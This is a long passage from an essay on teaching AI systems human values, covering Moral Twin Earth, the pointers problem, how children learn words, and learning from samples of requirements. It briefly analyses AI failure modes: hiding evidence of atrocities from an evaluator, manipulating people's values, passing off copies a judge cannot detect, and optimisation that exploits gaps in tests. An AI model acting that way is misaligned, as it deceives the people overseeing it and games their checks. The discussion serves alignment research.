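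Boyd thinks the property that regulates our use of "good" is a cluster of features, like health. The features of a healthy body tend to occur together because each helps maintain the others, or because some underlying process maintains them all. Boyd calls such a cluster *homeostatic*. No short definition of health covers every case, yet doctors can discover that someone who seems well is ill.

The human goods on Boyd's list include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. He argues that in moderation these support one another, and that arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. An action is good to the extent that it fosters these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together. The nurse's lie gave her patient sleep but took away some control over his life, and if nurses often lied, patients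 would stop trusting them. How much harm that does is a question for psychology and history.

One objection is that people have used moral words for different purposes. In the sixteenth century, for example, talk of the divine right of kings served kings and aristocrats. Boyd replies that it could do so only because talk of rights was often enough connected with other people's real needs. Similarly, racist theories of intelligence can be used to justify keeping people in poor jobs only because "intelligence" refers to a real trait in other contexts.

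Boyd calls the existence of this cluster a complex and controversial hypothesis, and admits that it depends on optimistic claims about human potential. If he is right, the prospects for teaching a machine human values are fairly good. A learner that studied people closely would have a reason to represent the cluster, because knowing about some of the goods would help it predict the others.

### Moral Twin Earth

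In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story about water on Twin Earth into an objection to Boyd. Väyrynen describes their case, and replies to it, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" for the same purposes as we do. They use it in reasoning about well-being, and they usually do what they judge to be good. But suppose the property that regulates our use of "good" is producing the most happiness, and the property that regulates theirs is following a rule that one could will everyone to follow. An Earthling says killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and her twin says it wouldn't.

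On Boyd's theory, the two people discussing the killing can both be right, because their words refer to different properties. That is the correct result for "water". Travellers who learnt that one planet's lakes held H₂O and the other's held XYZ would see that they had nothing to argue about. But the two people discussing the killing seem to have a real disagreement, and learning what regulates each other's words wouldn't end it.

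The same problem may arise between people on Earth. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons, 1996) discusses a dispute between Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick. According to Putnam, his colleague thought that all government spending on welfare, including public schools, was morally wrong. Both men were well informed and had thought hard about their principles, and more reflection seemed unlikely to make them agree. If different properties regulated their uses of "wrong", Boyd's theory would imply that the word referred to different things for each of them, so they were not contradicting each other.

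A defender of Boyd could try to define moral words by truisms that everyone accepts, such as that one ought not to do what is wrong. Putnam, Nozick and the twins could all agree to that. But Horgan and Timmons reply that such truisms are too thin to single out one property for "wrong" to refer to.

### Do the twins share a subject?

Väyrynen replies that Boyd's theory requires more than a causal link, because speakers must also be able to learn about the property by starting from roughly true beliefs and reasoning reliably. Suppose the two communities reflect for a long time without bias. If their uses of "good" converge, they were probably talking about the same thing from the start, and Boyd can accept that they disagreed about it. If their uses never converge, at most one community was getting closer to the truth about moral goodness. The communities must then differ in how they use the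 word, in their starting beliefs, or in their methods, and it is no longer obvious that their words refer to the same thing.

This weakens the objection considerably, but it doesn't help anyone who has to teach a machine. On this account, communities that never converge may be talking about different properties, and neither can tell from its own use of the word whether that use is the correct one. Väyrynen also notes that philosophers dispute whether people need to refer to the same property in order to disagree. Two travellers can disagree about which road to take without disagreeing about any fact. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think moral disagreement is mainly practical in this way.

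Other realists appeal to Lewis's reference magnetism. If moral goodness is much more natural than its rivals, both communities' words could refer to it, even though neither community uses the word quite correctly. "Water" would still refer to different things in the two communities, because H₂O and XYZ are about equally natural. This explains the difference between the two stories, but it needs a reason to think that some moral property is exceptionally natural. Physics is unlikely to provide one, since a definition of goodness in terms of particles would be at least as long as a definition of "strawberry" in those terms.

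In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) explains the stable reference of "wrong" without relying on Lewis's notion of naturalness. On this view, the correct interpretation of people is roughly the one that makes them most reasonable. If they use a word to decide what to avoid, it refers to wrongness, because wrongness is what it is reasonable to avoid. That may be true, but an interpreter needs to know a lot about what is reasonable before it can use this method. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo argue more generally that a theory of how moral words refer can't justify our conclusions about what is good.

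No theory of reference seems to settle the further practical question of how to act. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what we call right and everything about what the twins call right, but still has to decide which of the two to act on. An AI with teachers from both communities would be in the same position. It could learn exactly what each community's "good" refers to without learning what to do about the killing.

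### Wanting the real thing

Even a single teacher's values may have no clear counterpart in the AI's model of the world. John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. People who care about a latent variable, such as the happiness of strangers, want the strangers to actually be happy and would not settle for believing that they are.

Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the news rarely covers. The pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as one without it. When pictures show mass graves, she ranks the world low. The AI could conclude that she objects to killings only when they get into the news.

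Let u be the value of a world by her standards. She can't measure u, so she ranks worlds by E[u | pictures], the value she expects given the pictures she has seen. Suppose a genocide lowers u by 100 points, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that one is happening when the pictures look ordinary. The genocide then lowers a world's expected value by 100 points if the graves appear in the pictures, but by only 1 point if they don't. An AI that maximizes this expected value therefore gains 99 points by hiding the graves, even though hiding them saves nobody.

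Asking her to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would not solve this, because she can't predict everything the actions will cause. She may not even have the concepts to describe the actions, just as someone from the Middle Ages would have lacked the concepts to judge a plan for genetic engineering.

The function u takes its variables from her model of the world, which may be wrong. If the AI maximizes u itself, which is the obvious remedy, it will make her mistakes when it uses her model. If it uses a better model, some of the variables she cares about may not be in it.

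### Depression without a hidden cause

Wentworth's post raised several difficulties at once. Abram Demski's follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, separates them.

- *Amplified values*: people can't evaluate a whole world, and it is hard to say what evaluating it better would mean.
- *Compressed pointers*: designers can't write out human values in full, so a small amount of information has to direct the AI towards them.
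- *Identifiability*: many different values fit the same behaviour, as the planner-and-reward argument showed.
- *Ontology mismatch*: even a perfect description of someone's values uses her concepts, which the AI may not have.
- *Manipulation*: an AI that has to satisfy human values may change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski uses depression to illustrate ontology mismatch. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and other symptoms. Many psychologists think the symptoms just reinforce one another, with no hidden condition behind them. But a model with a hidden cause is simpler because it needs fewer links. Connecting five symptoms directly to one another takes 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 links, while connecting each to one hidden cause takes five. With 20 symptoms, it takes 190 links rather than 20. A mind with limited capacity therefore has good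 reason to use the hidden cause whether or not it exists.

Suppose people can think of depression only as a hidden cause of symptoms and want an AI to eliminate it, but the AI's more accurate model contains only the linked symptoms. The AI shouldn't convince people that depression is gone, and it would do a poor job if it adopted their model. Wentworth looks for the best translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of acting on the least bad one.

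Boyd's theory makes this example look less serious. If the symptoms of depression reinforce one another, they form a homeostatic cluster, and the word "depression" can refer to that cluster even though people are wrong about the hidden cause. The difficulty remains when only some of the symptoms are present. If a drug cures a patient's insomnia and tiredness but leaves him sad, people with the old model will want to know whether he still has the underlying condition. If there is no such condition, that question has no answer, and the AI has to decide how much each symptom matters.

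### Models that people would trust

As an alternative to translation, Demski proposes that an AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track what they care about. A person can have beliefs about how accurate the AI's model is without understanding it. Demski compares this to meeting a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in psychology and has just won a Nobel prize for a new theory of depression. The person would probably trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is more than their own.

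The AI's estimate has to match the true level of depression as the person conceives of it, not her own estimate, which an AI could easily match by deceiving her. The proposal therefore handles the genocide case well, because nobody who thought about it would believe that a model based on news pictures tracks how many people are being killed. It also gives the right result in the nurse case, because few people would believe that counting a patient's good nights tracks how well the nurse treats him.

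The proposal is less convincing when people can't judge the model. They trust the psychiatrist because they know something about universities, Nobel prizes and other patients. They may have no comparable evidence about an AI's reasoning, and an AI that benefits from their trust has an incentive to win it through manipulation. Demski treats manipulation as a separate problem. One remedy he considers is to have the AI serve the person as she is now, so that it gains nothing by changing her later. The AI's goal would then keep changing as she does, but he thinks that may be the best anyone can do for someone who isn't fully in agreement with herself.

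It is also unclear what the AI's estimates are supposed to track if the variable doesn't exist. Demski accepts that it is then up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of it. Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts shows how hard that can be. In Demski's version, nearly everyone in a society tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. If they learnt that there were no ghosts, they might keep all their values and drop the explanation. They might keep only the values they had never explained by ghosts, such as pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values the belief in ghosts had distorted.

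A commenter on Demski's post doubts that the discovery would matter so much, since most of a person's reasons for protecting her family don't depend on ghosts. The commenter is probably right about ghosts, but Demski is describing people who don't trust their own first reaction to the discovery. Even an accurate prediction of that reaction would not reveal what they value.

### A person's own standards

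June Ku has proposed a definition of the target for cases like this. Ku is a descriptivist. She thinks that what a person's words and desires refer to depends on a rule in that person's mind, which picks out different things in different possible worlds. For values, the rule lies in the person's *higher-order* standards, which they use to decide what to value. For example, a patient who is afraid of bad news might also hold the higher-order standard that fear shouldn't determine what he gets to know.

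*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the human brains in it. The AI looks for a decision procedure that matches the causal processes in a person's brain and gives the most compact account of its behaviour. It then works out what that person would come to value if she made better decisions by her own higher-order standards. Because brains are messy, the AI would simulate many ways she might develop. It would give the most weight to those that best satisfy her standards, and less to those that change her values through noise, bias or mere association.

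This gives a definite answer about the ghosts if the believers' standards favour one of the three reactions. It also doesn't require any property in the outside world to play the part of H₂O. Ku has written the proposal as a program for an infinitely powerful computer, which makes it unusually precise for a theory in this area, and at one point estimated that about 42% of the program's procedures had automated tests.

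The assumptions hide much of the difficulty, though. Ku says that the first version of the program takes the ontology of the world as given. That leaves the problem of mismatched models to whatever supplies the ontology. The AI also has to tell a person's standards apart from her biases. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* asked how the AI could measure distortion. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. That definition is reasonable, but the AI can apply it only after it has found the standards. Matching the brain's causes narrows the choice more than matching behaviour alone would, but the preference for compact accounts again raises the question of which language to use when measuring their length.

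Different people may also have different standards. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) argues that no purely procedural way of improving people's views would make all possible agents converge, because several moral outlooks are internally coherent and the result depends on where someone starts. Ku mostly agrees that no norms apply to all agents, but expects a lot of overlap among humans because they share an evolutionary history. The proposal combines humans' improved values into something like a centre of gravity. For Putnam and Nozick, that centre might be a moderate level of welfare spending, which neither of them meant by "right". It could be a sensible compromise, but whoever chooses the averaging method decides part of what the AI's "good" refers to.

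### Is "good" like "tree"?

Wentworth expects even an alien mind to have the concept of a tree. Some value words probably name concepts that such a mind would be almost as likely to have. Pain and hunger have effects throughout a person's body and behaviour, so anything that predicts people well will need to represent them. The same is true of health, and perhaps of friendship and trust.

It is harder to find something definite for "kind" and "rude" to refer to. An AI that models people has a reason to represent what they call rude, because this helps it predict who will take offence. But different communities take offence at different things, so the AI may form a separate concept for each community and no concept of rudeness in general. A concept of what people call rude also includes their mistakes about what is rude.

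The least tree-like part of "good" is how it weighs one thing against another. Suppose a lie gives a patient some comfort but takes away some control over his life, and a person counts one unit of control as worth w units of comfort. She approves of the lie if the comfort gained is more than w times the control lost. If w varies from 2 to 4 among thoughtful people, they all approve when the comfort gained is more than 4 times the control lost, none approve when it is less than 2 times, and they disagree in between.

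| Comfort gained per unit of control lost | Verdict on the lie |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Everyone rejects it |
| Between 2 and 4 | Some accept it and some reject it |
| More than 4 | Everyone accepts it |

Nobody can measure comfort and control in such units, but the example shows a limit of shared concepts. An AI could understand both goods perfectly and still have no reason to think that 3 was a more natural value of w than 2.5. Boyd would reply that the goods usually support each other, so they conflict less often than in the table. That reply applies to most of a nurse's work, but not to a patient who will sleep only if she lies to him.

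The middle row could have two causes. The first is that a single person may have no exact value of w, which would make "good" vague in the way "healthy" is. Boyd expects this kind of vagueness. For example, some populations fall between an old species and a new one, and a sharp boundary would misrepresent how species arise. He thinks the accurate response to such cases is to describe how they resemble typical ones and how they differ. If a case is vague for this person, an AI that chooses either option makes no mistake by her standards.

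Alternatively, two people may have definite but different values of w. The AI then can't avoid acting against somebody's standards, and theories of reference disagree about whether either person is mistaken. A realist thinks at least one of them is, while a relativist thinks both may be right about what they mean by "good". Studying how people use the word won't tell the AI which view is correct, because the realist and the relativist can accept all the same facts about usage.

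The top and bottom rows matter more for safety than the middle one. Putnam and Nozick disagreed about public schools, but neither would have hesitated over the hidden genocide. An AI could do a great deal of good without a complete theory of what "good" refers to if it acted alone only when every reasonable weighting gave the same answer. It would still have to recognise when a case belonged in the middle row. The nurse could have found this out by asking the patient, before the test results arrived, whether he would want to know.

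## Can shared biases and questions make up for missing concepts?

When the nurse asks "Would you want to know?", the patient can answer because they already share the concepts of a diagnosis and of bad news. A learner without those concepts could neither ask the question nor use the answer. Children also start without most adult concepts, yet they learn words from a handful of examples. If designers understood how, they might be able to give a machine whatever helps children do this.

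### How children narrow the choice

Suppose an adult points at Max, a Dalmatian, and calls him a "fep". *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) lists things the word could apply to, including all dogs, all spotted things, the front half of a dog, and all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Two- and three-year-olds still guess well. Many psychologists think children start with biases that exclude most of the candidates.

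A child with the *whole-object bias* takes a new word to name a whole object rather than a part of it, much as Quine's linguist did when he guessed that "gavagai" meant "rabbit". The *taxonomic bias* leads her to extend the word to things of the same kind. In one experiment, three-year-olds who heard a new word for a German shepherd applied it to a poodle rather than to a bone. A child with the *mutual exclusivity* bias expects each thing to have only one name, so if she already knows "dog", she will tend to attach a new word to something else in view. This can only be a weak preference, because one thing can have several names, as Max is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal.

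A child who has the same biases as the adults around her will use "rabbit" as they do, whether or not there is a further fact about what the word refers to, so these biases don't refute Quine. But she can copy the adults' concept so easily only because she was already inclined towards it. The biases can also mislead. Two-year-olds prefer to extend an object's name to things of the same shape, rather than the same texture, size or colour, and a learner that did this with "strawberry" would call a plastic one a strawberry.

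### Three Dalmatians

The biases still leave "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" as possible meanings of "fep". If the adult then labels two more feps and both are Dalmatians, all three meanings remain possible, but "Dalmatian" now seems much more likely. Three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if "fep" meant "dog".

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with the *size principle*. If a hypothesis h covers |h| objects, and the teacher picks examples at random from the objects her word applies to, the probability of any particular n examples is

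(1/|h|)ⁿ.

Suppose there are 10 Dalmatians among 100 dogs. The probability of seeing three particular Dalmatians as examples of a word is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand, if the word means "Dalmatian", and (1/100)³, or one in a million, if it means "dog". The examples therefore favour "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1. A learner who began by thinking "dog" 20 times as likely would still prefer "dog" by 2 to 1 after one Dalmatian, but would prefer "Dalmatian" by 50 to 1 after three.

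Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 adults and on groups of three- and four-year-olds, using animals, vegetables and vehicles. The table shows how often people extended a new word to other objects. In the children's experiment reported here, the adult labelled a single object three times in the one-example condition, so both groups heard the word equally often.

| Learners and examples | Same narrow kind (e.g. Dalmatian) | Same everyday kind (e.g. dog) | Same broad kind (e.g. animal) |
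|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, one example | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults, three of one narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, one example | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, three of one narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The children were evidently counting objects and not just how often they heard the word. An alien learner that didn't divide the scene into objects would have nothing to count.

The size principle also depends on the biases. If a learner gave every possible set of objects the same initial weight, its best hypothesis would always be the smallest one, which contains only the examples. It would conclude that "fep" applied to those three Dalmatians and nothing else.

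These results are also limited as evidence about the strawberry task. The children sorted only toys and the adults only photographs, so nobody had to decide whether a toy dog was a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that they studied only which objects a word covers, and that the essence of a concept may be harder to learn from a few examples.

### Which examples did the teacher leave out?

Ten thousand real strawberries did not help the learner distinguish "strawberry" from "thing with a strawberry's surface" when it only had to predict the labels. Under the size principle they do help, because the learner also has to explain why the teacher chose these objects. Suppose there are 1,000 real strawberries and 100 good plastic copies. Each real strawberry the teacher chooses then multiplies the odds in favour of "strawberry" by 1,100/1,000, or 1.1. After 37 of them, the learner would overcome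 the initial odds of 32 to 1 against "strawberry" that came from changing the programming language.

The reasoning that excluded plastic strawberries can also lead the learner to the wrong concept by excluding wild ones. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 strawberries come from farms, and that all the examples do. After 100 examples, the learner would favour "strawberry from a farm" over "strawberry" by about 38,000 to 1.

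The mistake comes from assuming that the teacher samples at random from everything she means. In the demonstration, someone bought the fruit at a supermarket, which sells neither wild strawberries nor plastic ones. If the objects are there for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the judge only labels them, then every concept that fits the labels explains them equally well, whatever its size. The learner needs to know how the teacher got her examples before it can conclude anything from what is missing.

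People seem to take into account who chose the examples they learn a word from. In one experiment, they generalised a word more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples than when someone without that knowledge did. Lewis and Frank later ran five experiments to check this result and found the same effect overall, but smaller.

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a method from 2016, includes the teacher's choice of actions in the problem to be solved. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes a person acting as she normally would. In the cooperative version, they play a game in which both are scored by her goal, which only she knows. She therefore has a reason to choose actions that inform the machine, which can score better by interpreting them as messages.

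Suppose there are only three objects (a farm strawberry, a wild one and a plastic copy) and three concepts she might mean. "Farm strawberry" covers the first object, "strawberry" covers the first two, and "looks like a strawberry" covers all three. She can show one positive example.

| She shows | If she labels whatever turns up | If she samples at random from what she means | If she chooses the most helpful example |
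|---|---|---|---|
| Farm strawberry | Fits all three concepts | "Farm strawberry" 55%, "strawberry" 27%, "looks like" 18% | "Farm strawberry" |
| Wild strawberry | Fits "strawberry" and "looks like" | "Strawberry" 60%, "looks like" 40% | "Strawberry" |
| Plastic copy | Fits only "looks like" | "Looks like" 100% | "Looks like" |

(The percentages assume that the machine initially assigns equal probability to the three concepts.) With a helpful teacher, one example is enough to identify the concept. But the machine has to be considering the same three concepts as she is, and both of them have to know it. The designer must also specify that the partner is this woman and not the whole process that ends at the button, the difficulty that stopped Steiner.

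### Concepts before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems have to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Their earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), shows what can go wrong otherwise. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows she can walk through the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

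Rane and colleagues turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some blocks had light-coloured notches that a person could walk through, and simulated people either knew this or treated the whole block as a wall. In the hardest case, someone who preferred pink but didn't understand notches reached pink in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. A standard learner confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. A learner that inferred her preference and her beliefs about the maze together got her preference right, because she had chosen pink in the one maze where she believed she could reach both goals.

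Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% for each of the other three. So people consider what someone else has noticed, although it takes some effort. The learner could also consider this, but only because the researchers had given it both ways of seeing a notch. Rane and colleagues accept that real situations have countless more features and that a fixed list like theirs would not be enough. A learner without the concept "unlocked" can't consider whether Alice has noticed that a building is unlocked.

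Another approach is to give the machine a human sense of which things are alike. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner would like it to avoid similar misdeeds without having to try each one first.

The researchers collected human ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They also asked people and 20 language models to judge how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learner then used one model's similarities at a time to learn the ratings, practising on 25 actions before the researchers tested it on the rest. The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the learner did and the fewer bad actions it took while learning. This was broadly true for ten kinds of rating, including honesty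 and fairness, though human-like similarities did not significantly help the learner predict how difficult new actions were.

A simplified version of their formula explains why similarity matters so much. Suppose the robot has received two penalties, y₁ and y₂. If the two old actions have a similarity of p to each other, and a new action has a similarity of c to both, the robot predicts a score for the new action of

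c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

With two penalties of −30, p = 0.5 and c = 0.6, the prediction is −24. If the robot wrongly puts c at 0.1, it predicts only −4 and may well go ahead. An equally large error in p, putting it at 0 instead of 0.5, gives −36. Wynn and colleagues also found in their data that errors about how new cases resemble old ones do more damage than errors about how the old ones resemble each other.

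These results support giving machines human-like concepts, but the experiment covered only short descriptions of actions and the average opinions of English-speaking internet users in the United States. A nurse who comforts a patient with the truth and one who comforts him with a lie would be very similar on most measures. The learner needs a measure on which that difference outweighs everything the two nurses have in common.

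Researchers can change which things a network treats as similar. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI "thinks" like us*, vision models tend to have trouble with things that are related in meaning but look different. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a method called AligNet, which first adjusts one model to match human similarity judgements. That model then produces a very large set of artificial judgements about triplets of images, and other networks learn from these. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* reports that the networks picked up human-like hierarchies of concepts without being trained on one. This method could make an AI group a strawberry with a banana rather than with a red ball. But a photograph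 doesn't show whether the strawberry is real, so people's judgements of photographs contain no information about that either.

### Does alignment need language?

People settle many misunderstandings by talking. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He treats alignment as what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent).

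LaCroix thinks the main cause of such problems is missing information, although they usually seem to come from conflicting goals. In the standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that gets the agent to do what she wants, even if their goals differ. Conversely, two parties with identical goals can fail for lack of information. Suppose one player picks a number, the other has to guess it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. They will nearly always lose unless the first player can tell the second the number.

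LaCroix concludes that solving hard alignment problems requires a very flexible way to pass on information. Language is uniquely flexible because we can combine words into phrases, and phrases into longer ones, to be as specific as we like. Behaviour is too ambiguous to replace it, as we saw with the rival rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, and too slow when the stakes are high. He adds that people's values change, so a machine with a fixed objective will go out of date, much as early AI programs failed because their programmers had to write every rule in advance.

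The number game is a convincing example, but the contract is less so. A contract controls an agent only if the principal can enforce it, and people probably couldn't enforce one against a machine much more capable than they are. LaCroix acknowledges that the economic model is an idealisation. The information also may not have to be conveyed through language, since a brain scan or a well-chosen demonstration might convey some of it. His weaker claim, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is much easier to accept.

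LaCroix doubted in 2024 that language models offered much hope, because he thought they handled the form of language without its meaning. He also said that a functional understanding might be enough for some problems, and current models can discuss the nurse's case in detail. But language still depends on shared meanings. If the teacher says "plastic ones don't count", a learner that already has the concept of plastic learns a great deal, but one that models the world as pixels also has to work out what the words mean.

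### Acting with several concepts in mind

A learner that can't tell which of several concepts the teacher means can keep them all and look for a case that they classify differently. The learner that sorted 16 objects by redness had three concepts left after six labels. All three classified eight of the ten unlabelled objects the same way, so the learner could safely act on those eight. It would need to ask at most two questions, about objects 9 and 10, to settle the rest.

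The learner that allowed every possible concept had 1,024 left after the same six labels, and they were evenly split on every unlabelled object. If it acted only where they all agreed, it would have to ask about every one of those objects. This kind of caution therefore depends on biases that narrow the list of concepts without excluding the right one. If the remaining concepts all concern appearance, they will all classify a plastic strawberry as a strawberry, and the learner will treat it as one without asking.

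The teacher also has to answer the right questions. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) study systems that learn from people's choices between two pieces of text. If two features always occur together in the data, adding more of the same data won't reveal which one people care about. For example, if answers about work are always formal, the system can't tell whether readers like the topic or the tone. Similarly, if every honest nurse in the training scenes leaves her patient relieved, the learner can't separate honesty from relief. A single scene with an honest nurse and an upset patient would separate them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend deliberately creating cases where such features don't occur together.

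They also warn that medical experts tend to ask about technical topics and to like technical answers, so a system that learns from people's own questions may mistake the experts' preference for a fact about good answers to technical questions. Similarly, patients who ask for their diagnosis are more likely than others to want it, so a nurse who learnt only from them would be too quick to tell other patients theirs.

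If no one is available to ask, a conservative learner can stay close to the examples the judge approved, but it needs a measure of closeness. A good plastic copy is closer in pixels to an approved strawberry than a wild strawberry is. An AI that compares whole plans, as in Yudkowsky's supermarket example, avoids this problem. Comparing plans is sensible for a task people have done many times, but it helps much less with a new task, such as curing a disease, where no approved plan exists.

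### When the learner can fool the judge

Asking works only while the answers depend on what the teacher means. When the AI tests a plastic copy on the pedestal, let d be the probability that the judge notices that it is plastic. If she means "strawberry", she presses the button with probability 1 − d. If she means "looks like a strawberry", she presses it every time. A press therefore favours "looks like a strawberry" by

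1 / (1 − d).

Suppose the copy is crude and she notices it 90% of the time. If she presses the button, that is 10 to 1 evidence for the wrong concept. But if she means the right concept, she will usually leave the button alone, which rules the wrong one out. She never notices a perfect copy, so she presses the button whichever concept she means. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and the AI learns nothing from the press.

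The outcome is worse if the AI doesn't know how good its copies are. Suppose it believes she would notice 90% of them, when she notices none. After three copies and three presses, it will favour "looks like a strawberry" by 1,000 to 1, which is as strong as the evidence from the three Dalmatians. The AI reaches this conclusion without trying to deceive anyone, because it has become better at making strawberries than it realises.

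If the AI describes the case instead of creating it, as Yudkowsky suggested, the judge can say no without first recognizing a copy as a copy. This is a large improvement, and a language model could do it today. But the AI has to choose which of many thousands of facts to describe, and it must include any that would change her answer. If its plan depends on chemistry that nobody understands, she may approve a fully accurate description without knowing what she has approved.

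### Small differences and strong optimisation

Even if questions remove nearly all the harmful rivals, the few disagreements that remain may matter more as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the AI's concept differs from the teacher's only by accepting one plan in a million that the teacher's rejects, and that these wrongly accepted plans are cheaper than the rest, as a plastic strawberry might be cheaper than a real one. If the AI considers N plans at random and carries out the cheapest one its concept accepts, it will choose a wrongly accepted plan whenever it finds one. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ.

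| Plans considered | Chance of choosing one from the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The rows differ only in the amount of searching. They all use the same concept, which would score 99.9999% on a test of randomly chosen plans. If plans in the gap were no easier than others, the search would not favour them and the risk would stay at one in a million. But concepts learnt from examples tend to leave out whatever makes the real thing difficult, so the gap will probably often contain the easier options.

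Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) make a similar point in *Alignment via Generalization*. A capable model asked to speed up a program might write sophisticated code that passes every supplied test but has a subtle bug on an untested input. Optimising an incomplete criterion can produce such a bug even if the model isn't trying to cheat.

### Learning from a sample of requirements

They published their proposal, *Aligned-PAC learning*, in October 2026. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of when success on a sample of examples extends to new examples.) Designers write many separate requirements instead of trying to express everything people want in one criterion. Each requirement consists of a way to measure errors, a range of situations to measure them in, and the largest acceptable average error. The aim is to find a model that would meet nearly all the requirements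 in a larger population, even though designers have seen only a sample of them.

Driving shows why separate requirements help. Suppose designers train a car to predict what human drivers do, and a hazard appears in the road once in 100,000 moments. A model that gives a 50% chance to hitting the hazard loses one bit of accuracy each time a hazard appears, or 0.00001 bits per moment on average. The same model might gain 100 times as much over a safer one by predicting slightly better how drivers drift within a wide lane, and it would then score better overall. If handling hazards were a separate requirement, better predictions in the wide lane couldn't make up for failing it.

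Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough. Suppose that errors range from 0 to 1, and that designers want to catch any model that breaks more than a fraction ε of the requirements by a margin of more than γ. After training, they draw

2 ln(1/δ) / ε

new requirements at random and test each on ln 2 / (2γ²) new examples, rounding both numbers up. A model that is worse than the limit then passes every test with probability at most δ. For ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this takes 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all. The figure doesn't depend on how large or complicated the model is.

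They also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements the current model fails. It produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each task. The method provably meets all the training requirements on average if some single model could meet essentially every requirement with room to spare, and if ordinary training can find a nearly optimal model for any set of weights. The second assumption is strong. Neither assumption implies that the result will meet requirements it wasn't trained on, and how many training requirements that would take is an open question.

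The testing theorem links observed requirements to unobserved ones by assuming that designers draw both independently from the same population after the model is finished. If they use the results to improve the model, they need new requirements for the next test. The population must also represent what people want, since a thousand nearly identical requirements could miss an important one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave this as an open problem. They suggest that an AI could write the requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model it is testing.

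This is much like the assumption behind the size principle, but applied to requirements instead of pictures of Dalmatians. The guarantee is valuable where people can list many kinds of failure and recognise each one, as they can for much of driving. But it allows a model to break up to 1% of the requirements, and a system that searches hard for the easiest plan may choose one that breaks exactly those. Suppose a hospital builds its population of requirements from patients' complaints, and an AI nurse passes all 600 tests. Patients who never found out that a nurse had lied to them couldn't complain about the lie, so none of the 600 requirements came from such cases.
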